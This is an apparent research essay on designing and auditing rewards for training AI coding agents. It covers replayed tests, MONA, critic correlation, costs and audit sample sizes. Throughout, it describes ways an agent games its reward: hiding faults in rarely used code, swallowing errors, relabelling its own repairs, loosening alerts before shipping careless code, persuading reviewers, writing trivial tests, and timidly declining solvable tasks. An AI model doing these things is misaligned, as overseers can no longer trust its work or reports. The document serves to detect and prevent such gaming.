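The fourth option avoids waiting by using a repository's history. If the training task comes from two years ago, the designer already knows which bugs people later found in the same code and which changes they needed. The system can run the tests written since then on the agent's patch, or have another agent do the next maintenance task on top of it.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could serve as a template, with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Before using a sequence, the team replayed the developers' patches in order and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, except where a later change had deliberately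 redefined the behaviour. So if an earlier test fails, the agent's code is the cause.

Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they started from their own patches. When success also required all earlier tests to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of attempts from those points ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

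This suggests that the accumulated tests capture most of what makes an agent's code hard for the next agent to work with. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reported less reassuring results in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed functions from a repository, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then worked on a real issue on top of either the rewritten code or the human original. It did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

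Some of those comparisons were small, and each model had only one attempt per task, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Patel and colleagues also examined the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. Subtle changes in input validation and error handling, which existing tests may not cover, were better predictors.

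Later tests are probably the better training signal. An attempt at the next task either succeeds or fails, so a single run gives little information about the patch it builds on. If the success rate is near 50%, measuring an effect as small as the 5.6-point average with a standard error half that size would take about 640 runs from each starting point. Individual patches may have much larger effects and so need fewer runs, but running one set of tests still takes far less compute.

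Replay may fail a correct patch because later tests, like other tests taken from real PRs, can check details that the task didn't specify. It may also miss bugs in the agent's patch, because the history records only the bugs that people found in the developers' version. Both studies used their methods for evaluation and did not train an agent on the results.

### Surviving without being correct

An agent can avoid a penalty for follow-up fixes by writing code that people rarely use or edit. A fault in a rarely used option may never produce a bug report, and a separate function for a special case is less likely to break something visible than a change to shared code. Tangled code may even last longer because programmers are afraid to edit it. The designer can reduce this incentive by treating unused code as missing evidence rather than as a success, for instance by granting the delayed part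 of the reward only after the new lines have run a certain number of times. The designer should also compare fix rates with those for similar files in the same repository.

The agent can also avoid the penalty by making timid changes, as Composer's clarifying questions showed. Suppose the penalty in the worked example is doubled to 5. An approved patch now earns 0.75 on average if it is correct and loses 1 if it is incorrect, so the agent does better to submit nothing unless it is at least 57% sure that an approved patch would be correct. Some restraint is welcome, but the policy may stop attempting hard tasks. Tracking how many tasks the agent attempts, and slightly penalizing it for declining those that hidden tests show to be solvable, would limit this.

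Some faults appear only after the window closes. A 30-day rule doesn't penalize the agent for a slow memory leak or a certificate that expires next year, so training would make such faults a larger share of those that remain. The designer can track a random sample of patches for much longer. If fixes made after the 30 days become more common in that sample as training goes on, the window is too short.

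The agent can also interfere with the evidence. Code that catches every error and keeps running will produce fewer incident reports, even if its results are wrong. An agent that later repairs its own patch could call the repair a refactoring or include it in a feature PR. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' PRs came from the same agent that wrote the original PR. Their method only considers PRs labeled as bug fixes, so it would miss repairs labeled as something else. The system should therefore classify later changes from the code and ignore the agent's descriptions.

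### The case for approving each step

Some researchers think that rewarding distant outcomes invites multi-step plans, such as hiding errors in one PR so that a later one looks successful. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get the reward, none of which is enough alone. Suppose an agent loosens an alert in one PR, then ships careless code in a second PR whose failures no longer trigger the alert. The first PR looks harmless and the second has a clean record for six months, so a reward based on that record would reinforce both.

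MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes but must not use the observed consequences of the action. The agent then gains nothing from setting up a future reward unless the overseer already considers the setup a good idea. In the example, a reviewer who saw no reason to loosen the alert would reject the first PR, without needing to guess what the agent had planned.

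Farquhar and colleagues tested this on programming problems where Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases and then code to pass them. Training rewarded the model for valid, correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same expected output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code was much better.

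This is a serious objection to delayed rewards, but MONA doesn't remove the original problem of persuasion. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater think an action will turn out well, and they note that letting the agent explain its action can make this kind of gaming more likely. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for training today's systems, partly because it may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

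Liang and colleagues want to stop the agent from influencing the evaluator's judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues want to stop it from influencing later events. A designer can get some of both protections by using outcomes to train the reviewer instead of the policy. The reviewer learns from what happened to patches by people and older agents, then judges each new PR when the agent submits it. Replay also fits this arrangement if each patch is rewarded separately, because the later tests come from a history that the agent can't influence. The protection weakens if the designer keeps updating the reviewer on the outcomes of the policy's own patches. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step gaming can return when approval depends on outcomes, even if training optimises only one step at a time.

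## Costs, order of adoption and audits during training

Waiting for post-merge outcomes delays part of the reward by weeks, whereas hiding a description takes almost no effort. A designer with limited resources has to decide which remedies to adopt first and how to notice when they stop working. The table compares what each remedy requires during training. Its last column gives the main residual loophole, the easiest remaining way to earn reward without a correct patch.

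| Remedy | Compute | Reviewer time | Delay | Wrong rejections | What it catches | Main residual loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding test results | An environment per task, then about a minute of tests per patch | None | Minutes | Correct patches that fail over-specific tests | Faults that the tests cover | Incorrect patches that pass thin tests |
| Hiding the description | Almost none | Probably more per patch | None | Correct patches that need explaining | Misleading text in the PR | Comments, names and code structure |
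| Using critics | From under a cent to $25 per patch | Some, to read the findings | Seconds to half an hour | Correct patches with invented faults | Faults the reviewer overlooked | Faults the critic also misses |
| Penalising claims | A model call per log, plus some reruns | None | Up to half an hour per rerun | Good work marked down for a true claim | False reports about tests, speed or behaviour | Silence, and true claims that prove little |
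| Waiting for post-merge outcomes | A model call per later fix | None beyond normal maintenance | Weeks or months | Correct code that people changed for other reasons | Faults that appear in use | Faults that nobody notices |

### Published prices

Most of the cost of testing comes from building the environments. *Change2Task* (2026), which describes a system that turns repository changes into tasks for agents, reports a cost of $1,710 for 900 tasks, or $1.90 each. The average task took 1.5 hours and 1.8 GB of storage, while security tasks took 2.4 hours. At the paper's compute price of about 33 cents an hour, the seven hours of testing for a training step of 512 attempts would add about $2.40.

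These prices don't apply to repositories that nobody can get to run. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), seven automatic methods built between 111 and 180 of 200 repositories, with images of roughly 1 to 4 GB. In *EnvAgent* (2026), the average number built ranged from 23.5 to 43.5 of 54. A designer should therefore expect to lose between a tenth and more than half of the candidate repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) calls a separate environment for every PR computationally prohibitive at scale. Its system builds at most ten per repository and runs the other PRs' tests in the nearest one.

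Where tests are sparse, *PatchGuru* (2026) offers a way to infer an executable check from natural-language text, taking 8.9 minutes and costing about $0.07 per PR. In training, that text should be the request alone, because including the agent's description would let the agent influence the check.

Prices for model review vary by a factor of thousands. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches that had all passed their benchmark's tests. The reviewers could run code, and each review cost $0.002 to $0.12, so reviewing a training step of 512 attempts would cost about $1 to $62. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15–25 and 20 minutes for a team of agents to review a real pull request. At that price, the same step would cost about $7,700 or more, so this kind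 of review is more suitable for merges than for rewards.

The cheap reviews were also weak. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they accepted 45–78% of the incorrect patches and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones. For Opus, the largest model, going from low to medium effort added five cents per review and caught 11 more of the 55 incorrect patches, while going from medium to high caught only one more. Shen and two colleagues preregistered only the Opus part of the study, and two of the three belong to a project that makes a review tool. Accepting some of the 55 patches may have been reasonable, because for 32 of them the bug report may not require what the failing test checks.

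There seems to be no published figure for how long an expert needs to audit an agent's patch. METR asked its maintainers to record their review times but didn't report them. *RepoGenesis* (2026) paid experienced annotators about $100 an hour to judge the quality of tests. Assuming an audit takes 30 minutes, each patch would cost about $50 to audit and a full training step over $25,000. Expert review is therefore affordable for auditing a run but too expensive for supplying its rewards.

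### Remedies that fail together

Two remedies work well together if one catches what gets past the other. Hiding the description pushes persuasion into comments and names, but neither can make a failing test pass. Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to cover, but a critic can write a new test for it. Post-merge outcomes can expose faults that all the earlier checks missed.

Other pairs of measures overlap. Once the reviewer can no longer see the description, penalising its claims helps only later readers. Hidden tests and replayed later tests both come from real PRs, so both can be too specific and reject the same valid design.

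A critic and a reviewer built on the same model are the most worrying pair. Suppose each approves a share f of incorrect patches and a patch needs both approvals. If ρ is the correlation between their errors on those patches, the share that gets through is

f² + ρ·f·(1 − f)

If f is 30%, 9% would get through when the two models' errors are independent, and 18% when the errors have a correlation of 0.42. If the errors are completely correlated, 30% would get through, so the second model adds nothing.

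*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Three Gemini models had nearly the same correlation with each other, 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were correct 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ̄ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ̄) independent judges, which is about 1.4 for these three models. The models compared pairs of answers, so the values for patches may differ.

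Choosing a critic from another company is still a cheap precaution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. That paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models also share more errors, so this precaution may become less useful as models improve.

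The critic's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of them, and replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and revise solutions to 116 contest problems without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three. When the weaker GPT-5.5 reviewed them, the share of correct solutions fell from 91.4% to 82.8%.

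Models may also remember the same public code. Opus accepted 71% of incorrect patches in reviews where it appeared to rely on its memory of the project's real fix, compared with 46% in the others. Shen and colleagues note that harder patches could explain the difference, and the coders who identified these reviews were also Opus models. A designer can reduce this risk by using private or recent code for some tasks and by requiring a reproduced failure.

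### Order for a repository with good tests

No published experiment compares orders of adoption, so any argument for a particular order has to be based on costs and loopholes. Masud and colleagues advise starting with the strongest check a task allows. In a repository with good tests, that means using hidden tests as a gate.

In the running example, the reviewer approves 20 of the 40 incorrect patches once the policy has learned to persuade. Only 8 of the 40 pass the tests, so the test gate reduces the approvals to about 4 if the two checks err independently. Hiding the description should come next because it costs almost nothing. If it returns the false approval rate to 30%, about 2.4 incorrect patches are approved. A critic should come third. If it breaks half of the incorrect patches that pass the tests, as Arbiter did with contest programs, and the reviewer approves 5% of the broken ones,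 the total falls to about 1.4. These estimates are too low if the checks miss the same faults, but they show why the expensive critic should run only on patches that have passed the tests.

Having a model review patches before the tests run makes sense only if enough of the patches are faulty. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), reviewing first added 5.6 seconds to each sound patch and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39% of patches were faulty. The threshold depends on the speed of the tests and the model, but running the tests first becomes more attractive as the policy improves and produces fewer faulty patches.

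Claim checks come fourth, mainly to keep descriptions accurate for later readers. Post-merge outcomes come last because they require deployed code and months of records. The designer should still start recording them on the first day, and can later use them to retrain the reviewer or the critic.

### Order for work that tests barely cover

Refactoring changes the structure of code while keeping its behaviour, and interface design is partly a matter of appearance and convenience, so the reviewer's verdict makes up most of the reward for these tasks. The training designer should therefore hide the agent's description of its change from the reviewer before adopting other measures.

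The next step is to collect whatever evidence running the code can provide. For refactoring, the system can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. For an interface, a judge can operate the program and cite what happened. Claim checks come third. The main claim about a refactoring is usually that behaviour hasn't changed, which comparing the two versions already tests.

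Post-merge outcomes should move up to fourth, ahead of critics, because they can show whether later programmers could work with the code. A reviewer trained on past outcomes can judge new patches without waiting for their outcomes. Critics come last because they can rarely prove a fault in a layout or a choice of structure, and an unproven objection may reflect blind spots that the critic shares with the reviewer. The system can give full weight to a failure that a critic reproduces and ignore the critic's opinions on style.

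This order leaves more room for persuasion than a test gate does. According to *The Verification Horizon*, tests scale well and are fairly hard to game but cover little of what users want; model judges also scale well and cover more but are easy to exploit; and expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. A designer without good tests should therefore use expert time for more frequent audits and train for fewer steps between them.

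### The audit

An audit compares the reward with verified correctness at each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the policy. It needs evidence that the reward doesn't use. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why more judges can't replace such evidence: without further assumptions, judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of the judges share. A workable procedure has five steps:

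1. Before training, hold back some tests for each task and keep them out of the reward.
2. At each checkpoint, draw a random sample from all the patches that the reviewer has judged since the last one.
3. Run the held-back tests, and have experts examine the patches that pass, along with a few that fail. Hide the reviewer's verdict, the reward, the checkpoint and the agent's description from them.
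4. Have the experts record whether each patch is correct separately from whether they like it.
5. Plot the false approval rate, the share of correct patches and the approval rate for correct patches beside the mean reward.

METR's study is a good model for the third and fourth steps. The maintainers who reviewed the patches didn't know whether a person or a model had written them, and they recorded functional faults separately from poor quality. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. An audit based on whether reviewers would merge a patch would therefore count many correct patches as failures.

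Tests can mislabel patches too. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their test-based labels against seven written rules and changed 11, eight of them from incorrect to correct. They rechecked every label because corrections limited to those the reviewer had contradicted could only have made the reviewer look better.

### How many patches to audit

Suppose the designer wants to detect a rise in the false approval rate from p₁ = 30% to p₂ = 40%. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of incorrect patches needed at each checkpoint is

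n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number of incorrect patches needed is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350. If 40% of patches are incorrect, the designer has to audit about 880 patches to find that many. At the assumed $50 each, that would cost $44,000 per checkpoint. With only 100 incorrect patches, the audit would reliably detect only rises of about 19 points or more.

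Stratified sampling divides the patches into groups and samples each separately. Here the groups should be approved and rejected patches, because the system already knows every verdict. Let A be the overall approval rate, e₁ the share of approved patches that are incorrect and e₀ the share of rejected patches that are incorrect. The false approval rate is

A·e₁ / (A·e₁ + (1 − A)·e₀)

In the running example, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 30%. Thousands of verdicts fix A almost exactly, so the audit only has to estimate e₁ and e₀. This reduces the sample from 880 patches to about 510, even if the designer still draws it at random. Taking 80% of the sample from the approved patches, where the uncertainty is greatest, reduces it to about 480. If the held-back tests are as good as the tests in the running example, about 140 of these patches fail them, which leaves roughly 340 for experts, at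 a cost of $17,000.

A larger audit at the start also saves work because every later checkpoint is compared with it. With 1,000 patches in that first audit, each later checkpoint needs about 320. Over ten later checkpoints, the total falls from about 5,300 patches to 4,200.

Sequential sampling stops as soon as the evidence is clear. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, auditors examine patches in random order and keep a running score. Each incorrect patch the reviewer approved adds ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, and each one it rejected subtracts 0.15. The audit raises an alarm at a score of 2.77 and stops without an alarm at −1.56. On average, it needs about 62 incorrect patches if the reviewer still approves 30% of them, and about 84 if that rate has reached 40%. A fixed sample with the same error rates would need 136. All three numbers assume the designer already knows the 30% baseline,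 so they aren't directly comparable with the 350 above. The designer should also set a maximum sample size, since an individual audit can run much longer than the average.

If each of 20 independent audits has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one during the run. Requiring a second sample to confirm each alarm cuts this to about 5%. It also lowers the chance of catching a 10-point rise at any one checkpoint from 80% to 64%, although the next audit will probably catch a policy whose gaming keeps growing.

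### When to stop a run

Mean reward alone can't distinguish approval gaming from real improvement. A run should stop if the reward rises while audited correctness stays flat and the false approval rate goes up.

A rising false approval rate doesn't by itself show that the policy is learning to persuade, because the rate can also rise as the policy improves. The remaining mistakes may be subtler, and labelling errors account for a larger share of the patches marked incorrect. Suppose auditors wrongly label 5% of correct patches as incorrect, and the reviewer always approves 90% of correct patches and 30% of incorrect ones. The measured false approval rate will be 34% when 60% of patches are correct and 40% when 80% are correct, even though the policy has not learned to persuade.

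To decide whether correctness is flat, the designer can calculate how much it should have risen. If the gain in reward came entirely from better patches, the share of correct patches should have increased by

gain in mean reward / (a − f)

where a and f are the average rewards for correct and incorrect patches at the last sound checkpoint. In the running example with review alone, a gain of 0.08 implies an increase of 0.08 / 0.6, or about 13 percentage points. An audit of 480 patches per checkpoint measures the change to within about 5 points. If it finds an increase of 1 point, the likely range is −4 to 6, far below 13. The designer can fix a rule before training: pause whenever the implied increase lies above the audit's 95% interval, then check whether f has risen, which would point to gaming, or only a. A clear fall in correctness should stop the run whatever the reward is doing.

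This pattern occurred in the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, where test results stayed high late in training while the share of solutions without detected shortcuts fell sharply. Masud and colleagues recommend that developers watch for reward diverging from accuracy and report how well the two correlate.

Once a run has stopped, the designer should read the incorrect patches that the reviewer approved and look for what they have in common. If they share a trick, the designer has to change the reward, perhaps by adding a test for the missing behaviour or hiding another kind of text. Live monitoring may reveal the trick before an audit does, as it did at Cursor. If the trick is a false claim, the designer may need to raise the penalty or the audit rate until the expected penalty exceeds the reward gained from the claim.

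Changing the reward doesn't necessarily stop the model from using the trick. If every attempt at a task uses it and the new reward doesn't penalize it, GRPO won't train it away. It is usually safer to resume training with the new reward from the last checkpoint that passed its audit. If the system has saved eight checkpoints since then, a binary search finds the first bad one with three audits.

The designer should also discard any data produced under the faulty reward that the system would otherwise reuse, for instance to train a reviewer. Deleting only the patches the audit caught isn't enough, because the audit covered only a sample and many other patches will contain the same trick. All attempts since the last sound checkpoint are suspect until the system rescores them with the corrected reward.

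### Keeping the audit out of the reward

Training the reviewer on an audit's labels, or adding the audit's held-back tests to the gate, may improve the reward. However, the policy then learns to satisfy those tests, and neither the tests nor the labels can any longer show whether it has found a new loophole. Auditing new patches from the next checkpoint doesn't solve this if the old tests still decide which patches are correct.

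Using an audit to choose between checkpoints has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have an actual false approval rate of 30%, and auditors examine 350 incorrect patches from each. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 26% on average. A designer who picks that checkpoint and reports its measured rate will make it look about four percentage points better than it is. Comparing many reward designs on one audit set has the same problem.

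Before training, a designer can reserve several separate groups of tasks and tests for audits. Once a group has been used to repair the reward or select a checkpoint, it can be added to the training data, and the next group can be used for audits. The first audit with the new group should cover both the current policy and the last sound checkpoint, because otherwise a difference between the two groups of tests could look like a change in the policy.
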